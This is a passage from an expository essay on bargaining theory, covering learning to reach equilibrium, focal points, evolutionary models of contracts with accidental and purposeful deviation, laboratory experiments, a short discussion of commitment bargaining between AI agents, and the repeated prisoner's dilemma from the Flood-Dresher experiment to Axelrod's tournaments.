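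An equilibrium in beliefs need not produce an agreement. The bargainers' conjectures may match the wasteful equilibrium of the demand game, in which each side demands 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3. Both may then demand 60 and get nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's conjectures. To show how this could happen, Aumann and Brandenburger imagine a car buyer who knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain. The buyer also knows what the statistics are, and so knows what the salesman expects. They do not put much weight on the example, but notably the knowledge in it comes from the past behaviour of a large population. They also note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can always "blunder into" an equilibrium. Populations that learn from experience can reach one without meeting any of these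 conditions.

### Learning to predict an opponent

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed that rational players could form accurate expectations by playing each other repeatedly. Each player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff over all future rounds.

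Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires each player's initial beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents are really using. If they do, the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Suppose a tenant always demands 40, but the landlord is 99% sure that the tenant chooses between 40 and 60 by tossing a coin, and gives the truth only a 1% chance. Each time the tenant demands 40, the odds in favour of the truth double. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 99, and the landlord is about 91% sure that the tenant always demands 40.

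Unlike Nash's participants, these players consider how their behaviour will affect their opponents later. The theorem also does not specify the division, because a repeated bargain has many equilibria and the players' initial beliefs help determine which one they reach.

The theorist John Nachbar objected that players' beliefs will rarely contain a grain of truth. Suppose each player believes the other acts at random with fixed but unknown probabilities. The best reply to the current estimate of those probabilities is nearly always a single action, so each player takes that action until the estimate changes enough to favor another. Neither is using fixed probabilities, so each has ruled out what the other is actually doing.

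Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games no initial beliefs and no learning rule would help. Their example is a coin-matching game for prizes. Players A and B each show heads or tails. If the coins match, B buys A a prize, and otherwise A buys B one. The prize depends on the faces, so two heads earn A an ice cream and two tails a milkshake, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. For players who think only about the current round, the argument runs as follows:

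1. Suppose that B's past choices lead A to predict tails. A then plays tails for certain.
2. If B can predict this, B plays heads, and A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising.
3. A rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent. If B expects heads with a probability of 0.127, for instance, B's utilities for the four outcomes have to balance at precisely that figure.
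4. After any given number of rounds, B could have arrived at only finitely many predictions, but B's utilities could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that they balance is zero.

Foster and Young extended the result to players who look ahead. A positive fraction of the time, some player's forecast is substantially wrong.

This matters much more for cheating and inspection, where each side wants to surprise the other, than for an established contract, where neither side has a reason to.

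The failure of prediction is also consistent with the mass-action reading. In the coin game, players who follow fictitious play keep mispredicting each other, yet their long-run averages approach the equilibrium, as Foster and Young acknowledge. In games of this kind, experience therefore explains equilibrium better than mutual prediction does.

### Expecting what the other expects

The American economist Thomas Schelling offered a different way out of the circle in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He studied tacit bargaining, in which the parties have to settle without talking. They can do so if one outcome, which Schelling called a focal point, stands out to both of them. Each looks for the outcome that the other expects them to expect.

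In one of his informal experiments, two people separately named heads or tails. If both said heads, A would get $3 and B $2. If both said tails, A would get $2 and B $3. If they differed, neither would get anything, so two players who each held out for $3 would get nothing. This is a small contract game, and nothing in the payoffs favours either contract. But 16 of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's position. Given what the As did, a B could expect about $1.45 from heads and only about $0.82 from tails, so the Bs who chose heads did better by accepting the contract that paid them less.

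People tend to say heads first, even though it is no fairer than tails and is not a sign of greater bargaining strength. No theory that considers only the payoffs can explain the result, because swapping the names of the two sides of the coin would leave the game unchanged. Nash's conditions for a reasonable bargain and Young's model both have this limitation.

Schelling thought that focal points also matter when people can talk, since a negotiation ends only when each side expects the other to concede no more. This could explain why so many negotiations end at a round number or halfway between two offers. He also applied the idea to limits in war. Enemies can tacitly agree to use no poison gas, as they largely did in the Second World War, but to agree on using only some gas, they would have to discuss how much and where.

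### Where salience comes from

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969), and treated precedent as an important source of salience. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes without warning. Both people wanted to resume the call, but if both rang back they would get the engaged tone, and if both waited they would stay disconnected. The residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller would ring back.

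Lewis defined a convention as a regular pattern of behaviour in which people expect each other to conform, prefer to conform if the others do, and have common knowledge of all this. The mass-action reading requires much less. A resident of Oberlin who had found that it works to wait after receiving a call and to ring back after making one could follow the rule without any view about what other people expect.

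The economist Robert Sugden argued in the 1980s that salience can come from experience. In *Spontaneous Order* (1989) he described a fishing village in Yorkshire where people gathered driftwood after storms. The first person to reach a stretch of shore could take what they liked and pile it above the tide line. Two stones on top marked the pile as theirs, and they lost it if they left it there for two more high tides. People already knew the principle of first come, first served from other parts of life, and Sugden thought that conventions spread this way, by analogy from one kind of dispute to another.

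This explains why focal points differ between communities, and why people from different places may fail to find one. It also means that the mass-action reading could account for much of Schelling's theory, because a focal point may be left over from many earlier bargains. But someone still has to decide which earlier case a new dispute resembles, and it can resemble several. Habit alone could explain why people say heads when the prizes are equal. It explains less well why most of the Bs said heads when tails offered them more money. Their choice suggests that they were thinking about what the As would do.

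### Bargains without precedent

In his 2026 essay on bargaining between advanced AI systems, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk revives two older doubts about whether reasoning leads to equilibrium. The economist David Pearce wrote in 1984 that, in the usual argument, each player works out the other's choice by imagining being in the other's position. This assumes that there is only one rational choice. If there are several, each player may choose a best reply to a mistaken guess. In the demand game, 70 is a sensible demand for someone who expects 30, and 30 is sensible for someone who expects 70, so rationality rules out almost no demand. Pearce added that tradition cannot guide the players in a situation without precedent, such as nuclear war between superpowers.

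The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued in 1995 that players may be unable to predict an opponent even when the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge. One could also assume that the players' beliefs are common knowledge, as Aumann and Brandenburger do for three or more players. Bicchieri found that assumption implausible, and noted that the players could still form wrong expectations if their beliefs were inconsistent to begin with.

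DiGiovanni's undated essay appeared after 21 June 2026, the date of a companion post it quotes. That post, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, dividing a resource. Each commits to a program, a procedure for making demands that can take the other's program into account. Their commitments are fully credible, they have no private information, and they need not consider their reputation with anyone else.

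Agents with these abilities can solve problems in which both want the same outcome but neither trusts the other, because each can promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. As DiGiovanni explained in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, such promises do not help when the agents disagree about which efficient outcome to aim for, so conflict is still possible.

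Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before he commits. But Alice can anticipate this and write her program to demand more if Bob looks first, since someone who looks is probably planning to adapt. Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible. But Alice's program can check for this too and demand more in response. Alice and Bob might also reason so similarly that each can treat their own choice as evidence of the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that this is reliable, because agents who share decision principles may still model the situation differently or notice different evidence.

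A numerical example shows why Bob might prefer not to look. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a clash leaves both with nothing, and Bob expects Alice to demand 70 if he looks first. Looking would leave him with 30. If he commits to 70 without looking, he expects 70q, where q is the probability that Alice's program accepts 30. Committing is better if q is more than 3/7, or about 43%. If Alice reasons the same way, both commit to 70 and get nothing, although neither made a mistake given what they believed.

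DiGiovanni claims only that these methods cannot guarantee compatible demands, not that conflict is inevitable or rational. One partial remedy is for a program to offer to renegotiate after a clash, but only with a counterpart that has not raised its demands because of the offer. Alice then gains nothing by demanding more because Bob is willing to renegotiate.

### What past bargains can supply

DiGiovanni rejects the reply, supported by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, that Bob could estimate q from Alice's past behaviour. Alice's earlier decisions depended on beliefs about other agents that she has since revised, and may have involved lower stakes or conditions in which outsiders could enforce an agreement. Bob cannot tell from her record how to extrapolate from those cases to this one. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges a similar worry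 about its own experiments, which is that evidence from current AI systems may not transfer well to future ones.

In a large population, q would be a frequency. Bargainers who sometimes looked first and sometimes committed blindly would learn how well each policy worked, even if they never understood why. In a one-time bargain, no such frequency exists, so Nash's participants would have nothing to learn from. DiGiovanni's argument therefore undermines the rationalistic reading, which Nash offered for games that people play only once. It does not refute the mass-action reading, because Nash never offered that reading for such games.

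Looking at the other side's behaviour also has opposite effects in the two settings. In Young's model, the side that consults more past demands gets a larger share. Those demands came from other people in a large anonymous population, so the present opponent cannot tell who has read about them and cannot take advantage of it. Bob can learn about Alice only by looking at her program, and she can leave him worse off for doing so.

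Even so, experience would not remove every clash. In a single population, some members might look first while others commit blindly to 70. When a blind member meets one who looks, the blind member gets 70 and the other gets 30. Two who look split evenly, and two blind members get nothing. As in Skyrms's mixture of greedy and modest people, each policy does better than the other when few people follow it, so the population settles into a mix, with 40% of its members committing blindly. Both policies then yield 42 on average, and 16% of meetings end in conflict.

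How widely DiGiovanni's scepticism applies depends on which bargains AI systems conduct. The companion post's examples range from algorithmic trading and litigation to diplomacy between national AI projects and norms for settling space. Trading programs meet so often that they could learn from results, much as Nash described. Negotiators of the first rules for settling space would have no comparable record and would have to rely on analogy or a focal point. DiGiovanni accepts focal points as a legitimate way to predict what bargainers will believe, but does not assume that both sides will see the same one.

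Experience can also mislead people who learned in places with different conventions, and learning programs have a similar problem. In a 2021 paper listed among the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Publications*, Julian Stastny and colleagues found that typical algorithms for learning to cooperate fail in bargaining problems when the players could disagree about which norm should apply. Programs that could follow more than one norm cooperated significantly more, but they could not avoid every failure, because cooperating with a wider range of partners also makes a program easier to exploit.

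## Does the outcome depend on what the adjusting parties aim at?

Most real bargainers fall between Young's landlords and tenants, who only reply to past demands, and DiGiovanni's agents, who reason about each other's reasoning. A tenant may guess what landlords will ask for next, or turn down a poor lease in the hope of a better one. A little foresight or purpose of this kind usually doesn't change the long-run division in the demand game, but purpose can change it in the contract game.

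### Clever bargainers

Saez-Marti and Weibull added one step of reasoning to Young's model. A clever tenant looks at what tenants, not landlords, have demanded, predicts how a landlord would reply, and chooses the best response to that reply. To do this, the tenant must know the landlords' payoffs, which ordinary tenants don't need to know.

Cleverness helps a side that has less information than the other. In the earlier case with samples of 20 and 10, if the tenants have the smaller samples and everyone is ordinary, the tenants get a third. Now suppose that some tenants are clever, and that a few tenants ask for slightly too much by mistake. A landlord with a sample of 20 concedes only after seeing a certain number of these mistakes. A clever tenant with a sample of 10 expects the concession after seeing half that number, and so raises the demand too early. But if several clever tenants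 do this in a row, their demands enter the record, and landlords who sample them concede. Half as many mistakes are now enough to move the landlords, and the stable split shifts to one half.

If both sides look at samples of the same size, it takes as many mistakes for a clever tenant to expect a concession as for a landlord to make one, so cleverness gains the tenants nothing. It also doesn't protect them from landlords' mistakes as long as some tenants are still ordinary, because a run of landlords making mistakes will eventually meet ordinary tenants, who give way as easily as before. The outcome is therefore still the Nash solution when everyone is equally well informed.

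### Accidents and purpose in a choice of three contracts

Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, kept the assumption that people reply simply to past behaviour but changed how mistakes are modelled. In the standard model, a person who departs from the best reply may name any contract, even one they like less than the present one. Naidu and colleagues doubt that such departures are accidental in economic conflicts. An employer who locks out demanding workers, for example, wants better terms. In their model, people therefore deviate only towards contracts that would leave them better off if the other side accepted.

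Their example has three contracts. Suppose that the two sides are tenants and landlords:

| Contract | Tenant gets | Landlord gets | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords' contract | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Middle contract | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Tenants' contract | 36 | 1 | 36 |

The landlords' contract has the largest product of the two sides' gains, so it is the Nash solution. The middle contract gives each side a third of the most it could get, which makes it the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

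Suppose everyone signs the landlords' contract, and then a share q of the landlords name the tenants' contract by mistake. A tenant who keeps to the old contract gets 5(1 − q) on average, and one who switches to the tenants' contract gets 36q. Tenants switch once q reaches 5/41, or about 12%. The other landlords then do best to switch too, and their payoff falls from 60 to 1. When mistakes are accidental, the side whose errors cause the change loses by it, because errors in the other side's favor give that side a reason to switch.

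Tenants who name the tenants' contract on purpose have a much harder task. Landlords will not give up a chance of getting 60 for a chance of getting 1 until 60/61 of the tenants are holding out. In the contract game, purposeful deviators must always make up more than half of their population, because they are asking the other side to accept less than it has, while accidental deviators never need more than half.

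| Change | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords' to middle | 5/17 of landlords (29%) | 60/80 of tenants (75%) |
| Landlords' to tenants' | 5/41 of landlords (12%) | 60/61 of tenants (98%) |
| Middle to landlords' | 20/80 of tenants (25%) | 12/17 of landlords (71%) |
| Middle to tenants' | 12/48 of landlords (25%) | 20/21 of tenants (95%) |
| Tenants' to landlords' | 1/61 of tenants (2%) | 36/41 of landlords (88%) |
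| Tenants' to middle | 1/21 of tenants (5%) | 36/48 of landlords (75%) |

To find the stochastically stable contract, one looks for the cheapest set of changes that leads to each contract from both of the others, and picks the contract with the lowest total. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, a draft of the article, give the totals for populations of equal size:

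| Contract | Total with accidents | Total with purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords' | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| Middle | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Tenants' | 0.37 | 1.69 |

When deviations are accidental, the path that needs the fewest of them goes from the landlords' contract to the tenants' (5/41) and then to the middle one (1/21), so the middle contract is stable. When both sides deviate on purpose, that path instead goes from the tenants' contract to the middle one (36/48) and then to the landlords' (12/17). The stable contract is then the landlords', which gives a landlord twelve times as much as a tenant, so purposeful deviation does not make the result fairer here.

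### Large temptations and small requests

The difference between the two results is general. Let one side get t and the other f(t) under the present contract, and let T and F be the most that each side could get under any contract. The present contract is easiest to upset when people on one side mistakenly name the contract that the other side likes best. The first side switches to its favorite contract once a share t/(t + T) of the second side has made this error, and the second side switches to its own favorite once a share f(t)/(f(t) + F) of the first side has. A contract is hardest to upset when these two shares are equal, which requires t/T = f(t)/F, the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition.

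People who deviate on purpose are most successful with small requests, because the other side gives up little by agreeing. The contract that best resists such requests is the Nash solution, as in Young's demand game.

In the earlier case, two parties share 100 and a rule bars the second from taking more than 50. A contract of 67 and 33 breaks down once 40% of either population deviates from it by accident. At 50 each, accidental deviations by 33% of the second party are enough to make the first switch, so 67 and 33 is more secure. If people instead deliberately ask for one unit more, the first party gives way at 67 and 33 when 50.4% of the second hold out, while the second gives way only when 50.8% of the first do. The contract therefore tends to shift in the second party's favour until both get 50.

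These last percentages are very close together. With many similar contracts, about half a population has to hold out whatever the terms are, and the choice between contracts depends on tiny differences. Small changes in the assumptions can then matter a lot.

### Why a smaller group gains

The outcome depends partly on the sizes of the two populations. If a change requires 75% of a group to deviate at about the same time, it is more likely in a group of ten than in a group of a hundred. When people deviate on purpose, these changes favour the deviators, so a group does better in the long run if it is smaller or deviates more often. When people deviate by accident in the contract game, deviating often is a disadvantage, because a group's errors lead to contracts that it likes less.

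In the three-contract example, suppose there are 100 landlords. The landlords' contract is stable if there are more than about 94 tenants, the middle contract if there are between about 79 and 94, and the tenants' contract if there are fewer than about 79. Losing a fifth of its members is enough to move a group from its worst contract to its best. There are usually fewer landlords than tenants and fewer employers than workers, so in practice this effect would tend to favour landlords and employers.

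O'Connor's models, in which a minority often ends up with less, need not contradict this. Her minority loses because it learns faster while a custom is forming, whereas Naidu and colleagues ask which established custom is hardest to upset. A small group could well lose in the first process and gain in the second.

### The demand game and the cost of deviating

In the demand game, the stable division is the same whether people deviate by accident or on purpose. The accidents that most easily upset a convention are demands for slightly too much, which people deviating on purpose would also make. Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003), in *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, compared two versions of best-reply learning and found a different simple test of stability for each. With accidental mistakes, they get the Nash solution in the demand game, as Young had. Naidu and colleagues get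 the same solution with purposeful deviations when the populations are equal in size. If one population is half the size of the other and both value money equally, the smaller one gets two thirds.

People's aims affect which deviations they make, but how often they deviate can also depend on the situation. Bergin and Lipman warned that a theorist who is free to choose how the rate of mistakes varies can make any convention the stable one. Eric van Damme and Weibull answered in 2002 with a model in which people can make mistakes rarer by taking care, and take more care when they would lose more from a mistake. They found that the standard results largely hold, so this kind of care may not change which convention lasts, at least in the games they studied.

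In bargaining, costs can matter more. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* uses the logit rule, under which the chance of a deviation falls exponentially with the payoff it sacrifices. The article combines this rule with both accidental and purposeful deviations, and reports matching results for the demand game:

| How people deviate | Contract game | Demand game |
|---|---|---|
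| In any direction, all equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
| Only by asking for more, all equally likely | Nash | Nash |
| In any direction, costly deviations rarer | "Logit" solution | Nash |
| Only by asking for more, costly deviations rarer | Equal payoffs | More equal than Nash |

Equal payoffs emerge in the contract game because the poorer side has less to lose by deviating. When people only ask for a little more, about half of either population has to deviate to displace a contract, so the number needed hardly differs between the sides. But someone who holds out against an established contract gets nothing, so a person who earns 10 under it risks 10, and one who earns 90 risks 90. The poorer side therefore rebels more often, and the contract that lasts longest is the one that leaves that side as well off as possible.

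The "logit" solution is stranger because a party can get less when its payoffs rise. If two parties share 100 and value money equally, each gets 50. If all the first party's payoffs rise by a tenth, the stable contract gives it about 47. This happens because its best possible payoff has gone up, which makes it more likely to abandon contracts that already suit it.

Both cost-sensitive solutions in the contract game depend on comparing the two sides' payoffs, which Nash's condition about the scale of utility rules out. The comparison is reasonable here because it concerns how often people on each side deviate, which one could measure.

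### How people deviate in experiments

Because the choice of rule determines the outcome of the contract game, several researchers have studied how people deviate in the laboratory. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* reports an experiment with 100 students in Hong Kong. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played a game with five contracts for 200 periods. Subjects saw their own payoffs and how many people in the other group had chosen each contract in the previous period, but not the other group's payoffs. More than 90% of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 (83%) asked for more than the best reply would have given.

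If people had deviated at random in the same situations, about 62% of their deviations would still have looked purposeful, compared with the 83% observed. The random rate is this high because most deviations came from people whose best reply was a poor contract, and nearly every other contract was better for them. The gap between the two rates is large, but in two of the six situations with enough data, deviations did not differ clearly from random ones.

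Subjects also deviated from their best reply more often when it was one of their lower-paying contracts, about 11% of the time compared with 2% or 3% for subjects who were doing well. According to the article, the pattern of deviations suggests that equal payoffs are the most likely long-run norm of the four. This evidence is indirect because 200 periods are far too few to observe a long run.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, ran 12 sessions with 20 students each. The students belonged to two groups that preferred different options, and each student earned more when more of the others chose the same option. Over 200 rounds, more than 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. Depending on the game, students deviated from the best reply between 1% and 9% of the time when it was their own group's favourite, and between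 13% and 79% of the time when it was the other group's.

Many of these deviations were clearly more than slips. People who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, while those who had just played a best reply deviated only 3% or 4% of the time. In exit surveys, some said they had wanted to signal to others that they were unhappy with the current state. They gave up money in one round hoping to change what others did in the next.

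With only two options, however, an unhappy person who deviates has to choose their own favourite. The Lim and Neary data alone therefore cannot show whether people are asking for more or erring more often when they do badly. The five-contract experiment is better evidence that people deviate on purpose, because it can distinguish between these explanations.

Experiments on networks have produced somewhat different results. In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2015) found that 96% of decisions were best replies, that costlier deviations were rarer, and that some people deviated more than others. They found little evidence that deviations were clustered. Their subjects did not know other people's payoffs or the shape of the network, so they had less reason than Lim and Neary's subjects to expect a signal to work.

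Lim and Neary also found that the rate of deviation depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the deviation itself, which contradicts the logit rule. The difference hardly matters for an established contract, because anyone who deviates from it gets nothing. Both the finding and the logit rule therefore imply that people with poor terms will deviate most.

A few deviations from best replies can determine what a group ends up doing. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) arranged groups of 20 people in a ring, linked each person to four neighbours, and had them choose colours for 150 rounds. Everyone earned one unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their assigned favourite colour. If everyone starts with their favourite and then only makes best replies, nobody changes. But two neighbouring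 deviations can start a chain of best replies that brings the whole ring to one colour if the bonus is one unit, whereas such deviations die out if the bonus is three.

The results matched. All three groups with the small bonus soon agreed on a colour, and all three with the large bonus stayed mixed, although only 4% of decisions were deviations. At the rate Mäs and Helbing estimated, a person makes a deviation that lowers their payoff by one unit about 18% of the time, and one that lowers it by three units about 1% of the time.

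Some subjects kept choosing their favourite colour even though they lost by it, and one seemed to be trying to break up a norm that had formed. These choices did not change the overall result in the ring. Mäs and Helbing then ran a second experiment in which people were linked only to people with the opposite favourite. It supported their hypothesis that patterned deviations can lead a group to a quite different outcome than random deviations do.

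The design of all these experiments partly explains their high rates of best reply. Lim and Neary showed subjects only the latest round and, for most of the session, gave them ten seconds to choose. Mäs and Helbing deliberately withheld the information subjects needed to plan ahead. The experiments therefore show how people deviate from best reply when they have little chance to use foresight, but not how much foresight they would use if they could.

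### What "without foresight" can mean

Mailath (1998) counts naive behaviour, in which people do not expect their actions to affect what others do, among the crucial assumptions of evolutionary game theory. Lim and Neary's signallers were not naive, because they did expect this. The model of purposeful deviation does not require that expectation. People in the model must know which contracts would pay them more, but a tenant who refuses a poor lease out of anger fits it as well as one who expects landlords to yield. The Hong Kong students asked for more without knowing what agreeing would cost the other side, so they cannot have worked out whether the other side would agree.

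A change that needs many people at once is harder to explain without foresight. Bowles and Naidu argue that purposeful deviation fits historical studies of institutional change, in which those who stand to gain push for new terms. In the three-contract example, though, 71 out of 100 landlords must hold out together to replace the middle contract with their own. If each landlord held out rarely and independently, that many would practically never do so at once. Real strikes and lockouts reach such numbers because somebody organises them, and organisers try to predict how the other side will respond. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* cites a result by Jonathan Newton that the Nash solution also emerges when pairs of people can decide jointly, so some cooperation need not change the terms, but a union that plans a campaign departs further from the model.

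None of these people aims at the long-run division. Landlords who hold out for a better contract are not trying to maximise a product of payoffs, and tenants who rebel because they have little to lose may not care whether the two sides end up equal. In that sense nobody needs to foresee the bargain, but its terms can still depend on what people want. In the contract game, two societies with the same payoffs and the same habit of responding to past play can settle on different contracts if people in one make random errors and people in the other hold out for more.

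## Were truces between repeated opponents reached without foresight?

People who meet opponents at random, as in Nash's mass-action setting, have no reason to reward or punish them. Rival firms, neighbouring states and armies in opposing trenches face the same opponent repeatedly and can do both. Each side may hold back from attacking because it expects the other to hit back, so a truce can be an equilibrium even if nobody outside enforces it.

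Expecting retaliation need not involve much thought or foresight. A soldier may get into the habit of not firing because he notices that the enemy fires whenever his own side does. He may also copy a quiet unit next door, or do what the men he relieved told him to do. Letters and diaries from soldiers of the First World War give some idea of which of these happened.

### The prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat and the folk theorem

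Theorists usually study such truces with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. Most theorists also require R > (T + S)/2, so that the players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

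Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against someone who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against someone who defects. So in the only equilibrium both players defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Defecting is also the myopic best reply to any past behaviour. Members of a large population who learn which action yields the most against strangers will all learn to defect, so the mass-action reading predicts no truce here.

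Repetition makes it possible to respond to what the other player did. A player using *tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until the other defects once, and defects for ever after. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w that the same two players meet again. Against tit for tat, someone who always defects gets T once and P from then on. Someone who defects once and then makes peace gets T followed by S, instead of R twice. Neither is worthwhile if

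w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, cites a theorem he published in 1981. If w meets both conditions, no strategy does better against tit for tat than tit for tat itself. With the payoffs above, w must be at least 2/3, so the players must meet at least three times on average.

Tit for tat on both sides is then an equilibrium, but so is constant defection. According to the *folk theorem*, players who care enough about the future can sustain any pattern that gives each of them more, on average, than the other could hold them down to (P in the prisoner's dilemma). Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, note that the theorem supports constant defection and many other wasteful patterns just as easily as cooperation. Repetition can therefore explain how a truce lasts, but not why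 two parties have a truce rather than a war, or on what terms, because there are again too many equilibria, as in the demand game.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first known experiment with this game at RAND in January 1950. A contributor to the online discussion *fairness vs goodness* names the two players as Armen Alchian, whose paper on selection among firms appeared the same year, and John Williams of RAND. They played 100 rounds with these payoffs, as given in Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, with Alchian's first in each cell:

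| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Alchian cooperated in 68 of the 100 rounds and Williams in 78, so they must have cooperated together in at least 46. The equilibrium of a single round, in which both defect, was a poor prediction of their play.

Both players wrote down their thoughts as they went. Alchian began by expecting both of them to defect, while Williams saw early on that they could gain by cooperating and started to do so. After about ten rounds both were mostly cooperating. But Alchian resented Williams's larger payoff and occasionally defected, and Williams would defect in the next round. In his notes Williams complained that Alchian "can't stand success" and called him a "stinker" and a "shady character".

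This was a quarrel about how to divide a surplus. If both had cooperated throughout, Alchian would have earned 50 and Williams 100. If both had defected throughout, they would have earned 0 and 50. Mutual cooperation was therefore worth 50 more to each of them than mutual defection. It is also the Nash bargaining solution of this game, but Alchian seems to have compared the totals instead of the gains. Each time he defected against a cooperating Williams, he gained 0.5 and Williams lost 2. The counts imply that Williams finished 25 ahead instead of 50, but Alchian narrowed the gap at the expense of his own total, which was at most 44 instead of 50.

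The endgame is the clearest evidence of foresight. Alchian and Williams both cooperated from round 83 to round 98, Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. Their notes show that they had thought about the last few rounds beforehand, and Alchian had worried about how to be the first to defect.

In a comment included in Flood's 1952 report, Nash denied that the experiment tested the equilibrium of a single round. He saw the 100 rounds as one long game, in which a strategy is a complete plan that includes reactions to the other player's moves. Constant defection is still the only equilibrium outcome of that game. Neither player can punish a defection in round 100, so both will defect then whatever happens in round 99. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. But Nash also pointed out, as Friedman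 and Oprea report, that patient players can sustain cooperation if the game has no end. He thought 100 rounds were too many for anybody to reason back through, so people would behave much as they would in an endless game until near the finish.

Nash added that the results would have been quite different if the players had rotated among many opponents and had not seen the others' choices until the end. This is close to the setting of his mass-action interpretation, though he did not use the term. He evidently did not expect that interpretation to cover a long contest between the same two people.

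Later experiments confirm that cooperation depends heavily on the chance to respond. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, pairs played for 60 seconds and could change their action at any moment. In most cases, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. It was less than half that when the game was divided into eight periods, and close to zero when people played only once.

Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested that people playing the same game repeatedly tend to start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. Alchian and Williams fit this description, but one player has to move first towards the better equilibrium, and will lose by it if the other does not respond. To study how this happens, the economists David Cooper and John Kagel had two-person teams play and analysed what teammates said to each other. Cooperation grew mainly because teams cooperated first, hoping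 to persuade their opponents to do the same. The teams were improvising, so the strategies they discussed differed from those that a standard statistical method inferred from their choices. Behaviour that looks like a fixed rule such as tit for tat may therefore come from people thinking about each move.

### Copying a rule that retaliates

Reciprocity could still develop without foresight if people copied whole rules of conduct rather than single moves. Axelrod (1984) made this idea famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. He invited researchers and computer hobbyists to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The main tournament had 63 entries, and the winner was tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. Axelrod then simulated evolution by making the programs that scored well more numerous in the next generation, and tit for tat again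 did best.

Suppose that randomly matched pairs play ten rounds with the payoffs used earlier, and that each player either plays tit for tat or always defects. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 each, and two defectors get 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player gets 9 and the defector gets 14. Tit for tat earns more on average when more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%, uses it. Above that threshold its share grows, even if people only copy whoever does well. They don't have to predict retaliation, because retaliation is part of the rule they copy.

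Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It was "nice", meaning that it never defected first, and it was also retaliatory, forgiving and clear. He offered it as a model for human cooperation in a wide range of settings. Ken Binmore, in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a review of Axelrod's later book of the same name, would keep only retaliation from this list, and only for contests between two players. He made four main objections:

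- Game theorists had known for more than 25 years that cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game.
- Tit for tat ended Axelrod's simulation with little more than a sixth of the population. When Bruce Linster varied the starting shares systematically, it was the most common survivor only about a quarter of the time.
- When Linster started instead with the 26 simplest strategies, grim trigger took more than half the population, and it never forgives.
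- In much longer simulations with random mutations, Daniel Probst found that nice strategies did well at first but eventually lost to "mean" ones, which begin by defecting.

The simplest mean strategy is *tat for tit*. Its user defects until the opponent also defects, then cooperates until the opponent defects again. Two people who use it both defect in the first round and then cooperate for good. But when one of them meets a tit-for-tat player, the two repeat a three-round cycle of defections and average 2 each per round, instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A few users of either rule would therefore do badly in a population that uses the other, so both rules are conventions. Which one takes over depends on the initial mix of rules in the population.

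Axelrod argued that mean strategies did well only while there were gullible ones to exploit. Binmore replied that this is true of players who always defect, but not of tat for tit. In 2000, Axelrod defended forgiveness by pointing out that grim trigger came 52nd out of 62 in his second tournament, because one exploratory defection by an opponent set off permanent conflict. Axelrod's result and Linster's are compatible, since a strategy's score depends on which others are present. So the simulations support only the modest conclusion that imitation can produce some kind of reciprocity if enough people already practise it.

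### The quiet sectors of the Western Front

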